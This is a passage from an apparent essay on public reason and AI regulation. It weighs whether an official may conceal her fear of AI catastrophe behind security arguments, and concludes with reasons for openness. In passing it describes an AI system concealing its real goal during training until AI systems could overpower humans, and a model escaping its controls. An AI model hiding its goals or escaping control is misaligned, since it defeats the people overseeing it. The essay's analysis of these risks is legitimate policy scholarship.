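Carey would require the official only to declare that she no longer thinks security sufficient. Under Billingham's condition, she would have to ask again whether she knows of anyone to whom the rule cannot be justified. There are probably more such people now that the security benefit is only 8. A consequentialist would weigh the good a correction would do against the harm. Because the official thinks the rule is worth 48 (50 plus 8, less 10), she would be strongly tempted to leave the old speech uncorrected.

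She might be wrong to think that a correction would make people reject the rule. A listener who hears only about security sees a benefit of 8 and a cost of 10. If she also tells him about catastrophe, he needs to see only a little more than 2 in extra benefit to favour the rule, which is just over 4 per cent of her own estimate of 50. Even if he thought she was exaggerating the danger twentyfold, he would count it as 2.5 and could still accept the rule, because the total benefit of 10.5 would exceed the cost of 10.

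The official could also try to raise the security estimate back above 10 by changing what she counts. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against working out how cost-effective a project is on longtermist assumptions, then asking for government money because the result meets a threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They object that governments that paid for every such project would spend more than most citizens would accept. An official who included the lives of future generations in a "security benefit" without saying so would make the same mistake, and readers of her figures could not tell.

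### What a rule's scope can show

A hidden reason can affect which models a rule covers. Most criminals cannot use a model until a company releases it, so testing before release is a natural response to the threat of misuse. Someone who fears losing control of AI has reason to worry earlier. Shulman and Thornley describe how an AI system might perform well in training while concealing its real goal until such systems were collectively powerful enough to defeat any human response. A company could be using such a system to write its own software before releasing it.

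Suppose the official in Case 1 extends her tests to models that companies use only internally. A thief might steal an internal model, so she estimates that the extension adds 1 to the security benefit, but it also adds 3 to the cost. Security still seems to justify the wider rule, since the total benefit is 15 and the total cost is 13. But the wider rule's surplus is only 2, while the original rule's is 4, so the original rule is better on security grounds.

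Since that better alternative is available, the official is still in Case 1 for released models but in Case 3 for the extension to internal models. To satisfy Schwartzman or Quong, she would have to give her real reason for covering internal models or leave them out.

Critics can look for other provisions that fit one reason better than the other. For example, an official who worried only about criminals and rival states might exempt her own country's armed forces, while one who worried about losing control of AI would want to test the military's models too.

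A mismatch of this kind is evidence of another reason, but not proof. Suppose 20 of every 100 officials have a hidden fear of catastrophe, and 15 of those 20 would extend the rule to internal models. Of the other 80, 20 would also do so, perhaps because they worry about theft or want to stop companies from avoiding the tests by delaying release. Then 15 of the 35 officials who choose the wider rule, or about 43 per cent, have the hidden fear. Knowing that an official chose the wider rule more than doubles the probability that she has the hidden fear, but anyone who accused her of it would probably still be wrong.

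Critics could more fairly ask her what the provision is for. If she says it is meant to prevent theft, they can ask whether a less burdensome rule about guarding models would do so. If she resists every less burdensome rule without explaining why, their suspicion becomes more reasonable. A narrow rule does not prove her sincere either, since she may have wanted to cover internal models and lost the argument inside the ministry.

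### The emergency argument

The official might accept all this and reply that ordinary standards of honesty are wrong for a danger to everyone alive. She may think the stakes excuse hiding her real reasons if doing so makes the rule more likely to pass.

She could find some support in Rawls's own theory. Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose in the original position, an imagined situation in which they do not know their place in society, their religion or their philosophy. Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential risk and equal political liberty* that people in this position would care greatly about reducing existential risk. They doubt that democracy always minimises that risk, and conclude that these people have reason to reject Rawls's requirement of equal political liberty. If existential risk can count against democracy, it might seem able to outweigh a duty to be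 candid.

But Porter and Gibbons also say that nobody currently knows which political systems would minimise the risk. An official who deceives the public for the sake of safety assumes she has similar knowledge, that people will handle the danger worse if she tells them about it. The first part of their argument also gives her a reason to be open. If people would care about existential risk without knowing their own religion or philosophy, she has less reason to treat her concern as a creed that others cannot share.

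Schwartzman says that a judge tempted to subvert an immoral law by lying must weigh the value of justification against the moral right she would protect. The official can also appeal to a right, the right not to be killed. But a judge in a slavery case can see whose rights the law violates, while the official relies on a disputed forecast that people will be killed and a second forecast that the rule would help.

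Her estimate of 50 already allows for the chance that no catastrophe will happen, but not for mistakes she has not noticed. If she has only exaggerated the benefit, the emergency argument holds up fairly well. In Case 4, for example, the rule would still be worth 15 if the benefit were 25 instead of 50. A mistake about the direction of the effect would be more serious. The tests might hold back careful companies while a careless one abroad moved ahead, and so increase the danger by as much as she expected them to reduce it. The rule would then be worth −60 instead of 40. She would have to be more than 60 per cent sure that the rule helped before deceiving people to get it passed could be worthwhile. Her deception would also hide the rule's purpose from the critics best able to correct her.

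Other officials can make the same argument for opposite policies. One might believe that slowing AI down will let a hostile state dominate the world, but publicly object only to the paperwork. The public would then hear the two officials debate hackers and paperwork without learning that both were worried about catastrophe.

The people who overestimate the danger are the most likely to decide that it justifies deception. Shulman and Thornley describe the reverse problem among AI developers, where those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a dangerous system. Suppose each of ten officials has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the stakes justify a lie. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will lie without good reason, even though each official is unlikely to be wrong.

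Higher stakes also make outside scrutiny more valuable. A council that sets a bad speed limit can change it next year, but people may not get a second chance if they lose control of AI. If the official talks only about hackers, researchers who want to improve her tests will look for better ways to measure hacking skills. They will have no reason to help her detect a model that conceals its goals.

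Concealment can also damage the rule's standing with the public. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people come to see governance as legitimate through visible authorship, intelligible reasons and "credible second looks". The official's rule has a visible author, but people cannot take a second look at a reason the official has concealed. The article also argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. A beneficial rule could face one too if people discovered that its author had misled them about its purpose.

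The official also needs evidence that openness would defeat the rule, since Andy Burnham and Bernie Sanders have both voiced fears about AI escaping human control. An emergency gives her a better excuse for keeping technical details secret than for hiding her fear. If she knew exactly how a model had escaped its controls, publishing the method might help someone repeat it. She could still tell the public that she feared a catastrophe, explain why she was withholding the method, and show it to legislators with security clearance.
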